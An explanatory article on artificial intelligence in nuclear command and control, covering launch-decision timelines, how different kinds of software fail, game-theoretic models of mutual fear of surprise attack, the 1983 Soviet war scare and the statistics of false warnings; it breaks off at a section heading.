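# Arms Control and Restraint Norms for AI in Nuclear Command and Control

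## Nuclear command and control and the places AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and networks that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders, and send its nuclear forces orders they can authenticate. Computers have run parts of it since the Cold War. Over the past decade, military planners have begun to consider newer kinds of artificial intelligence for the same work, and diplomats and scholars have asked whether rival nuclear powers should keep AI out of some of it. The question matters because a leader in a crisis may have only minutes to decide, and because each state has to guess what its rivals have installed.

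American doctrine separates NC3, the machinery, from nuclear command and control (NC2), the President's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) lists five functions that NC3 must serve: looking after the forces (training, deployment, maintenance), planning their use, monitoring the world for threats and targets, reaching a decision, and directing the forces afterwards. Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many ordinary military sensors and networks also feed into these systems, or could.

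So the phrase "AI in NC3" covers very different things. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, starts from the dullest case, a staff officer whose word processor completes phrases in a report. Nobody objects to that. At the far end is the order to use nuclear weapons, where Lin thinks the use of AI absurd on its face. Nearly every serious proposal falls somewhere between, and it helps to sort the proposals by the role they give to software:

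- Supporting functions keep forces and networks in working order. Software might predict which missile part is about to wear out, or spot an intruder in a communications network.
- Decision support gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides.
- Authority to launch is the power to order or fire nuclear weapons without a person's approval.

Mistakes in decision support can be more serious than mistakes in maintenance software, which may only waste a spare part. A head of state could be given false information that appears to be fact.

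### A launch decision, minute by minute

In the United States, only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The hardest test of this arrangement is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), this requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and a rapid launch by the commanders of the forces. Some writers call this option "launch under attack".

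The case for launch on warning is that silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit at known locations and cannot move before an attack arrives, whereas bombers can take off and submarines can hide. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* adds that the command system is also vulnerable. Critics opposed launch on warning in the early 1980s, when hints emerged that it had become part of Pentagon policy. The issue outlasted the Cold War because the Minuteman ICBMs stayed on high alert (National Security Archive, 2019).

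Missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) estimates how the United States would use the 30 minutes, and the timetable below follows it. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer and later a well-informed critic of launch on warning. His timetable is one expert's public estimate, not an official schedule. The right-hand column applies the three roles to his steps.

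| Minutes after a Russian launch | Step | Role open to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust | Decision support |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Decision support |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the President and connect advisers | Supporting function |
| 9–10 | Head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options | Decision support |
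| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | Decision support |
| 10–17 | President deliberates | Decision support; authority to launch if software replaced the President |
| 17–17.5 | President names an option and proves his or her identity | Supporting function |
| 18–20 | Pentagon war room sends the order | Supporting function |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Supporting function; authority to launch if software replaced the crews |
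| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos | None |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | None |

American submarines would start firing only at minute 35 to 40, because they need longer to launch and have less reason to hurry. According to Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, a submarine needs about twelve minutes to launch, compared with two for an ICBM.

Automation has gone furthest in detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that existing warning systems are semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the output. Machine learning could improve these systems. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators spend less time on false tracks. Agahi also describes software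 that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, and software that would detect a faulty sensor from its unusual readings.

The warning teams then assess the signal, with about three minutes to make their first report. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the Pentagon, describes how human analysts weigh the data against the international situation. A signal counts as a viable threat only if two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, confirm it. On Blair's timetable, the radar data arrive after the President has heard the briefing.

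The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This might well speed up analysis. But if a single model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, one error in the model can corrupt both interpretations, which weakens the protection the two-source rule provides. Agahi stresses that software good at detecting a launch may still lack the political and military context an analyst uses to judge whether the launch is a threat.

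Meanwhile, the President has joined an emergency conference with whichever advisers the officers could reach. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join speak only if the President asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, then explains the options. These come from a book of prepared war plans in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps near the President at all times. If there is time, the President can ask Strategic Command for an alternative.

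AI would be used here as decision support. Chambers and colleagues recommended better tools for showing a President the situation quickly, and a language model that condenses incoming reports would be one such tool. Lin mentions software that suggests courses of action to commanders, and software that works out the best flight path for a cruise missile long before any conflict. He considers the second use much less risky because people have time to check the result.

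To give the order, the President reads out codes from an identity card called the "biscuit". The Secretary of Defense cannot veto the order. The Secretary may help confirm that it came from the President, but an officer at the Pentagon can do that instead. The war room then sends a message, half the length of a tweet by Blair's estimate, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that unlock the weapons and authenticate the order. AI has a modest role in these steps, mainly in protecting the networks. Lin also sees a use for AI in controlling physical access to the weapons, since pattern-recognition software can identify a person by gait. People also make mistakes at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

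The missile crews are the last people in the chain, and a launch cannot be reversed after they act. If a state replaced them or the President with software, the software would hold authority to launch. Lin's claim that no serious proposal has emerged to entrust the decision to a computer is a little too strong. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites two American authors, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build a counterpart to Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing launch authority to a lower-level official if contact with the leadership failed.

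Blair's timetable gives the President about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. None of these figures is official. All three start with a flight time of about thirty minutes and subtract the steps before and after the decision, but they differ on how long those steps take. An attack by a submarine close to the coast would leave even less time. On Blair's schedule, its warheads could land while the President was still deliberating.

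The attention given to the thirty-minute scenario is arguably misplaced. Chambers and colleagues call a comprehensive attack on US nuclear forces the least likely of the extreme circumstances in which a President might want to launch promptly, though also the most consequential. They report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. In their account, a real decision would move back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do, often over hours or days, and a launch would be a possible result but not the expected one. The Congressional Research Service likewise thinks that prompt launch may no longer dominate US plans.

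If they are right, the risk from AI changes but remains. A slower crisis gives people time to check a machine's output, but it also allows a large number of summaries, translations and target assessments to influence how leaders understand the crisis. Many of these are written with AI outside the nuclear system.

### Three kinds of software and how they fail

The type of program matters. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alarm if a radar return has a certain speed and heading. Engineers can in principle trace how an input led to an output. These programs fail when something happens that the programmers did not foresee, or when false data satisfy the rule.

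A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from examples. Engineers give it sensor recordings labelled with the right answers, and training adjusts a vast number of internal values until the program sorts the recordings well. Lin stresses that people generally cannot turn those values into a rule anyone could understand. Classifiers typically fail on inputs unlike their training examples, which is a problem for nuclear warning because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in an October 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, add that secrecy restricts the collection and sharing of what data exist. They warn that a classifier might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack, and that an enemy might tamper with the training data.

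A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Its mistakes are hard to notice because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Shanahan considers the current models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He worries less about a chatbot in the war room than about an analyst elsewhere who uses one to draft an assessment. Other people build on the assessment as it is passed to more senior officials, and those who finally advise on nuclear options may not know that a model was used. He worries even more about AI agents, which act across computer networks with little or no supervision, so a mistake may take the form of an action.

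One of Lin's tests for a lower-risk use of AI is whether developers can compare the output with a known correct answer. They can run a missile classifier on test launches and count its errors, but they have no known answers for checking a model's estimate of what a rival leader intends.

### What states are known to have done

Very little is publicly known about how countries use AI in nuclear command and control. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any specific nation used it there for any specific purpose. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, called the way each country's military integrates AI "a well-kept secret."

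The American record is the fullest. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quoted this testimony in a September 2025 article but found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. By June 2026 that conclusion had become hard to maintain, at least for supporting functions. That month the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that progress continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The Defense Innovation Unit's plans point towards decision support in missile warning. None of these accounts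 describes an American programme to give software authority to launch.

American specialists also disagree about whether less AI would be better. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system, above all in early warning, but not in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

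Mennesson and Harjani find no mention of NC3 in Chinese official documents on AI, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan that Beijing published in July 2025 does not cover military uses. Chinese experts debate what AI could add to situational awareness, precision guidance and missile targeting. Mennesson and Harjani believe that both China and the United States have been exploring how to integrate AI into NC3, but cannot tell whether China's official silence reflects inattention or a wish to keep rivals uncertain.

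Russia is the hardest case to judge. Its Soviet inheritance makes people suspect automation, and Schwartz and Horowitz treat an automated Russian launch threat as a danger worth planning for. Their argument is about what Russia could do, so it isn't evidence that Moscow has put modern AI into its nuclear command system.

Secrecy about AI in nuclear command creates its own risk. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is adding AI to its nuclear command, or considering reducing human oversight, could be destabilising even if mistaken.

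### What counts as arms control

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. The term usually brings to mind a treaty that caps or bans some weapon, but this broader definition requires neither a treaty nor disarmament. It covers two rivals who install a hotline, and two rivals who each keep a certain kind of software away from their missiles because each expects the other to do the same.

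Such cooperation can be more or less formal. Under a tacit norm, nobody signs or announces anything, and each side holds back for as long as the other appears to. A political declaration states the intention without making it legally binding. Mennesson and Harjani put the November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over nuclear use in this category. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, since it amounted to the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. A treaty legally binds its parties and normally defines what they may not do, often with a way to verify compliance.

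For most weapons, a state can choose among these forms of restraint with some idea of what the other side has. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software runs in its command posts. A tacit norm about AI would therefore have to hold even though states could observe very little of each other's behavior, and a treaty with inspections would require each government to give inspectors access to some of its most closely guarded systems.

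## How mutual fear can start a war neither side wants

Rival governments that cannot see inside each other's command posts must each guess whether the other is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such guesses could by themselves start a war that both sides wanted to avoid. He wrote the paper for RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and later included it as a chapter in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

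He begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. Even if he doesn't think so, he may worry that the householder expects him to shoot. This reasoning can continue through any number of layers of "he thinks I think", and each layer gives both men a reason to fire in self-defence.

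This can also happen between people who are not enemies. Two business partners face the same choices as the two men with guns if each could run off with the joint funds and each suspects the other of considering it. The danger arises because moving first is better than moving second, and neither party can be sure of the other. For a nuclear-armed state, the noise downstairs might be an ambiguous sensor reading or an unexplained movement of a rival's forces. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis and neither fears that the other will strike first.

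### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether an agreement can help depends on what each side most wants. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses two simple games to distinguish the cases.

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit will catch it, but the others will get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so none has reason to leave unless he suspects that another will. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and invite each to accuse the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by accusing, whatever the other does, so both accuse and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

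The tables below apply the games to a crisis. Each cell gives the outcome's rank for the state, then for its rival, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

**Stag hunt**

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **State strikes** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
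| **State strikes** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how a state ranks peace against a successful first strike. In the stag hunt it prefers peace, so an agreement to hold back needs no enforcement as long as each side believes the other will keep it. The parties lack that confidence, but a hotline or a visible change in how they deploy their forces may supply it. In the prisoner's dilemma each side would gain by breaking its promise, so a promise made for a single encounter is worthless. Jervis argues that the outlook improves if the game repeats indefinitely. Each side may then give up its ability to cheat, provided the other does too. That requires some way to detect cheating and some later penalty for it. Specialists disagree about which game describes restraint on AI.

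Cooperation is harder in international politics than the stag hunt suggests. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years. States also face the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its sea lanes open, but any such fleet could also threaten other countries' trade, coasts and colonies, whatever Britain intended. Officials may also overlook the cooperative outcome. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building one, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

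Jervis thinks that the harm a state would suffer if exploited contributes most to the dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but one that cannot has to act on the first ambiguous sign. This is why a missile submarine at sea has a calming effect that a missile in a silo lacks. Jervis adds that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive nuclear forces are hard to tell apart, since an accurate missile that could hit a silo in retaliation could also hit it in a first strike.

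### How much fear is enough

The tables rank outcomes but do not show how frightened a state must be before striking looks like the safer choice. For that, the outcomes need costs. Let peace cost nothing, and let the other outcomes cost the state as follows:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | B |
| **State strikes** | F | M |

F is a state's loss if it strikes first while its rival waits. This includes the damage from retaliation, so it is likely to be very high between nuclear powers. B is the state's loss if it waits and its rival strikes first, and M is its loss if both strike at once. In a stag hunt, F is above zero because even a successful first strike is worse than peace, and B is higher than M because a state that is going to be hit anyway does better by striking at the same moment.

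Suppose the state thinks there is a probability p that the rival will strike. If it waits, its expected cost is p × B. If it strikes, its expected cost is p × M + (1 − p) × F. Striking is the cheaper choice when

p × B > p × M + (1 − p) × F,

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

**p\* = F / (F + B − M)**

The state strikes if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is greater than p\*. This threshold depends on F, the loss from attacking a rival that meant no harm, and B − M, the loss from waiting when the rival did mean harm. Schelling gives the same rule in terms of odds, saying that a state should strike when the odds of an attack exceed F/(B − M).

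Suppose, for illustration, that F = 60, B = 100 and M = 80. The threshold is 60 / (60 + 100 − 80), or 0.75, so the state holds back unless it is at least 75 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a new weapon makes a first strike more effective and F falls to 20, the first-strike advantage (B − F) grows from 40 to 80 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The state now needs much less evidence to strike, even though its rival has done nothing and it likes peace as much as before.

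The formula also shows why nuclear weapons can have the opposite effect. If both sides have forces that would survive any attack, striking first is nearly as ruinous as being struck. With F = 95, B = 100 and M = 98, the threshold is about 0.98, so a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before pre-empting it. Anything that makes retaliation less reliable lowers the threshold, as AI could by helping a state find hidden missiles.

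No government can measure these losses, p is a matter of judgement, and the formula gives the leader only two choices. It is still useful because it separates how likely an attack seems from how likely it has to seem before a frightened leader acts. People tend to confuse the two when they call a crisis dangerous.

### How small doubts grow

In Schelling's first model, mutual fear did not add to the risk of war when both sides were below the threshold for attacking and knew it, although he had expected each side's fear to multiply the other's. He gave each player a known chance of attacking without good reason, through madness or by mistake. His pay-offs put the threshold at 0.5. When the chance was 20 per cent on each side, both players took it into account and held back, so the risk of war came only from those two original chances. When the chance was 80 per cent, both attacked at once.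 There was no intermediate outcome, because two players who reason perfectly and know the same facts either have sufficient cause to attack already or can see that neither has.

A spiral of fear requires some imperfection in what the two sides know or how they react. Schelling found one in the warning system, which can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. With the same equipment, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A state that starts to think an attack more likely will sensibly accept weaker evidence before it responds. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Depending on the equipment and the harm each kind of mistake would do, the danger may level off at a higher level or keep growing.

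Both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive, but each would rather keep its own sensitive whatever the other does. The choice of alarm settings is therefore a prisoner's dilemma within a larger stag hunt over whether to go to war. Schelling observes that an agreement on the settings would be hard to verify because they are largely decisions about how long to wait and how sure to be, which an inspector cannot see. He thought states might do better to visibly reduce their own ability to surprise the other side. The richer state might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. But he warned that some improvements in warning could cause more false alarms on both sides.

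Doubt about a rival's character, like a faulty radar, can lead a government to act against a threat that isn't there. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two governments that must decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither did, but a few would build it regardless, and no government can tell for certain which kind it is facing. A government only slightly less aggressive than those few will build as a precaution against them. A slightly milder one will then build because of the first two groups, and so on through progressively milder governments.

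In an invented example, a government's cost of building the weapon is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Being without the weapon when the rival has it brings a loss of 12, and having it when the rival does not brings a gain of 0.5. Governments with a cost below 0.5 always build, and they make up 5 per cent of the possibilities. Faced with a 5 per cent chance of meeting one of them, any government with a cost below about 1.1 will build too, which raises the share to 11 per cent. Repeating the calculation raises it to 17, 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 per cent. An arms race is then certain, even though 95 per cent of possible governments would not build if they were sure their rival would not.

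Baliga and Sjöström also show when the chain breaks. Suppose the same 5 per cent always build, but every other possible government has a cost above 5. A 5 per cent risk is then not enough to make any of them build, and the precautions stop there. The chain also doesn't start if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants. The danger comes from having many possible rivals, each only a little more nervous or aggressive than the last.

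Talking can help, even though every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a motive to sound peaceful. Economists call statements that carry no direct penalty and bind nobody "cheap talk". The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), identified the incentive to misrepresent one's strength and resolve as one of the two main ways in which rational states can end up fighting. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find a pattern of messages that works. Ordinary governments send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive ones, who hope to catch the others unarmed. Moderately tough governments send a hostile message because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds the weapon. If only one is hostile, both sides build it. If both are friendly, ordinary governments don't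 build it, which occasionally leaves one of them unarmed against an aggressive rival that does. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, exchanging these messages reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero.

Baliga and Sjöström note limits to this result. Cheap talk can reduce doubts about what a rival wants, but it cannot fix a warning system that raises false alarms, and it does not help if the first-strike advantage is so large that each side would attack even a peaceful rival. In practice, governments do seem to listen to their adversaries. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled threatened states that can respond by arming, seeking new allies or striking first, and found that even cheap talk by an adversary could change beliefs about its intentions.

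The spiral can occur even when neither side doubts whether its rival is aggressive. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two sides with slightly different estimates of how much peace is worth. It distinguishes a predatory motive for war, the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour, from a pre-emptive motive, the loss avoided by not being attacked while waiting. When both sides know the same facts, peace can last if the predatory motive is weak. When their estimates differ even slightly, peace also depends on the pre-emptive motive.

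For two equally armed sides, the condition for peace is that the threshold p\* exceeds 0.5, so each side must be willing to wait even if it thinks an attack is as likely as not. In the example with F = 60, p\* is well above 0.5. With F = 20, it is exactly 0.5, so a state may see no sign of an attack but has no margin if the two sides read the situation differently.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that more weapons can make war either more or less likely. Moderately powerful weapons can encourage war because they make a surprise attack much worse for the victim without making war costly enough to deter the attacker. Very destructive weapons usually deter war. They offer this as one reason why semi-automatic weapons have contributed to civil wars in Africa, while nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War. An imbalance of power can also reduce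 the risk of war, since the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from attacking first, but only if the weaker side can still do serious damage.

### Leaders who can back down, and wars that did not happen

In all of these models, leaders face a choice between waiting and attacking, but real leaders can also concede. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, examined games in which striking first carries an advantage but nobody ever does it, and identified four general conditions that keep a crisis stable. The option of ending the crisis by conceding is central to his argument, and it gives a leader who fears an attack an alternative to suffering it or launching one.

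In the earlier example with F = 60, striking is better than waiting only if the chance of an attack is above 75 per cent, and at that point the expected cost of striking is 75. A leader who could concede at a cost below 75 would therefore never strike, however frightened. With F = 20, conceding would have to cost less than 50 to rule out a strike. A larger first-strike advantage therefore also does harm by shrinking the range of defeats that a leader would accept to avoid war.

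This argument works well for a crisis that unfolds over days, but less well for a launch decision that a president has minutes to make. Conceding works only if the rival hears the concession and calls off the attack, and nobody can call back a missile in flight. The person deciding must also believe that conceding would be less harmful than war, but may expect one concession to invite further demands. The result also depends on how the game is set up. *Crisis stability games* (1993) extended a model of escalation in two ways and found that the solution could change from no pre-emption to pre-emption, depending on the structure of the game and the values given to the outcomes.

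Nuclear war may not fit the stag hunt. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), by the economists who wrote the arms race paper, finds that fear feeds on fear only when conflict does fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the game is more like chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who is convinced that the other will not swerve has more reason to swerve. In the notation above, the game is chicken when M is higher than B. Attacking an attacker then only makes things worse, so fear of an attack is no reason to launch one. If that describes nuclear rivals, leaders should worry more about failing to deter the other side than about frightening it. Which game applies depends on whether a state could still retaliate after a first strike. If the strike might destroy its command system, B rises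 above M and the game is a stag hunt again.

The historical record also casts doubt on the theory. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that one side started mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. Among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these had other causes. Reiter argues that such wars are rare because striking first is politically damaging, since the attacker looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of allies and its own public. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study that the Pentagon has released, similarly describes moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason why the United States did not exploit its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

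Drawbacks of this kind belong in F, so the formula is compatible with the rarity of pre-emptive war, which suggests that thresholds have usually been high. Leaders who understand the danger may also avoid the crises in which it would be greatest, and crises that are avoided produce no wars to count. More importantly, none of Reiter's 67 wars was fought between two nuclear-armed states, so the record is little guide to how leaders would act if they might lose their forces and their command system within half an hour. Reiter's count is a strong reason to doubt that fear alone often starts wars, but a much weaker reason to accept a small additional risk of a nuclear one.

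### The Soviet war scare of 1981 to 1983

The best-documented case of a nuclear power trying to calculate whether its rival was about to strike is the Soviet programme RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began RYaN as a joint programme to detect the preparations.

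Officers in Western capitals received lists of things to watch for, such as lights on late in government buildings, blood drives and unusual movements by senior officials. Much of what the public knows about this comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. By his account, many officers did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters took the reports as evidence of danger.

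RYaN also included a computer model that compared the overall power of the two countries using some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors, according to a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015. It set American power at 100. Soviet specialists reportedly thought that their country was safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40, and by 1984 the model put it at 45. The score depended on the programmers' judgment about which factors to include and how much weight to give each. It described only relative strength and could not be used to tell whether anyone in Washington intended to attack.

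Relations got worse while the programme grew. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into defences against ballistic missiles, which Soviet planners could read as a way to weaken their retaliation and so make a first strike less dangerous for the United States. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach their command centres in about ten minutes. In terms of the formula, they had reason to think the harm from waiting was increasing.

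In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war. That year it included new communication procedures and periods of radio silence. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. If he had advised raising it, each side would have been reacting to the other's precautions, as in Schelling's model of the warning systems. The advisory board later judged his decision lucky but poorly informed, since he did not know how anxious Soviet leaders were.

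How serious this was remains in dispute. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. It treated much of the alarm as propaganda meant to stop the missile deployments. The advisory board thought this was too complacent. It had seen evidence of military measures that made little sense as propaganda, because the Soviet Union had tried to keep them quiet. It warned that relations might have been on a hair trigger without Washington's knowledge.

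The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the board was wrong. He finds that RYaN was still taking shape in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc intelligence services did not expect an attack during the exercise. They also had sources inside NATO. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at its headquarters, later said he had told his superiors that no attack was under way.

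There is good evidence of a general Soviet fear of American intentions and of some forces going on alert, but there is no public evidence that the Soviet leadership came close to ordering a strike. The scare therefore supports the theory's claim that fear makes a state more ready to react, but we can learn little from it about how close anyone came to ordering a strike.

Reagan's response fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them none was planned. In a televised speech in January 1984, he stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.

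## How AI in warning, targeting and tracking changes that fear

AI in a warning system can change how likely an attack seems to a leader who fears one. AI that finds hidden missiles can change how likely an attack has to seem before striking first looks safer than waiting. AI can also change how long leaders have to think, and the prospect of a rival's future AI may give a state a reason to act years before any crisis.

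### False warning

Suppose a missile sensor monitors events such as sudden bursts of heat. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless events for an attack. When it raises an alarm, an officer may assume that the chance of an attack is 99 per cent. The right figure depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the two:

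**chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.01)**

In peacetime, perhaps 1 event in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million events, 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise an alarm for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events, so only about 1 per cent of its 10,098 alarms would be real. In a crisis, the officer might expect worse of the rival and put the prior at 1 in 100. An alarm from the same sensor would then have a 50 per cent chance of being real.

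If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises from 50 to 99 per cent. The American two-source rule relies on this gain, but a single AI model that interprets both sources can undo it. The table starts from the crisis prior of 1 in 100 and shows how quickly the gain shrinks.

| Chance that the second source repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance of attack after two alarms |
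|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last section's example, a state struck once it was more than 75 per cent sure of an attack. A leader who believes that two alarms came from independent sources would pass that threshold, even if the true chance of an attack was still 50 per cent.

No government publishes its real error rates, and tests may give a poor idea of them. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes a warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It might pick up patterns that exist only in the simulations, and mistake a conventional strike or a single demonstration explosion for the start of an all-out attack. A crisis produces more of these unfamiliar events, so the false alarm rate could rise just as officers become more willing to believe an alarm.

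Four well-known false alarms had different causes:

- In November 1979, screens at US command posts showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing.
- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip filled American displays with changing numbers of incoming missiles. Again the sensors themselves showed no attack.
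- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.
- In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on.

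AI would probably have helped in 1980, because the kind of software Agahi describes, which looks for odd sensor readings, might have found the faulty chip. It could have made 1979 worse, because the exercise data described a realistic attack and an analysis program would have classified it as real. In 1983 the useful information was Petrov's idea of what a first strike would look like, and in 1995 it was a letter from Norway, neither of which was in the sensor data.

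AI could also lower the false-alarm rate. If it fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, officers would see a tenth as many false alarms. Each remaining alarm would be more convincing, though, and a single one in a crisis would mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. That figure is justified only if the lower rate holds in a crisis.

Governments also worry about missing a real attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Swedish institute SIPRI, that fear of missing a fast, stealthy strike may push states to automate further and faster, including with systems they have not tested enough.

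### Finding hidden missiles

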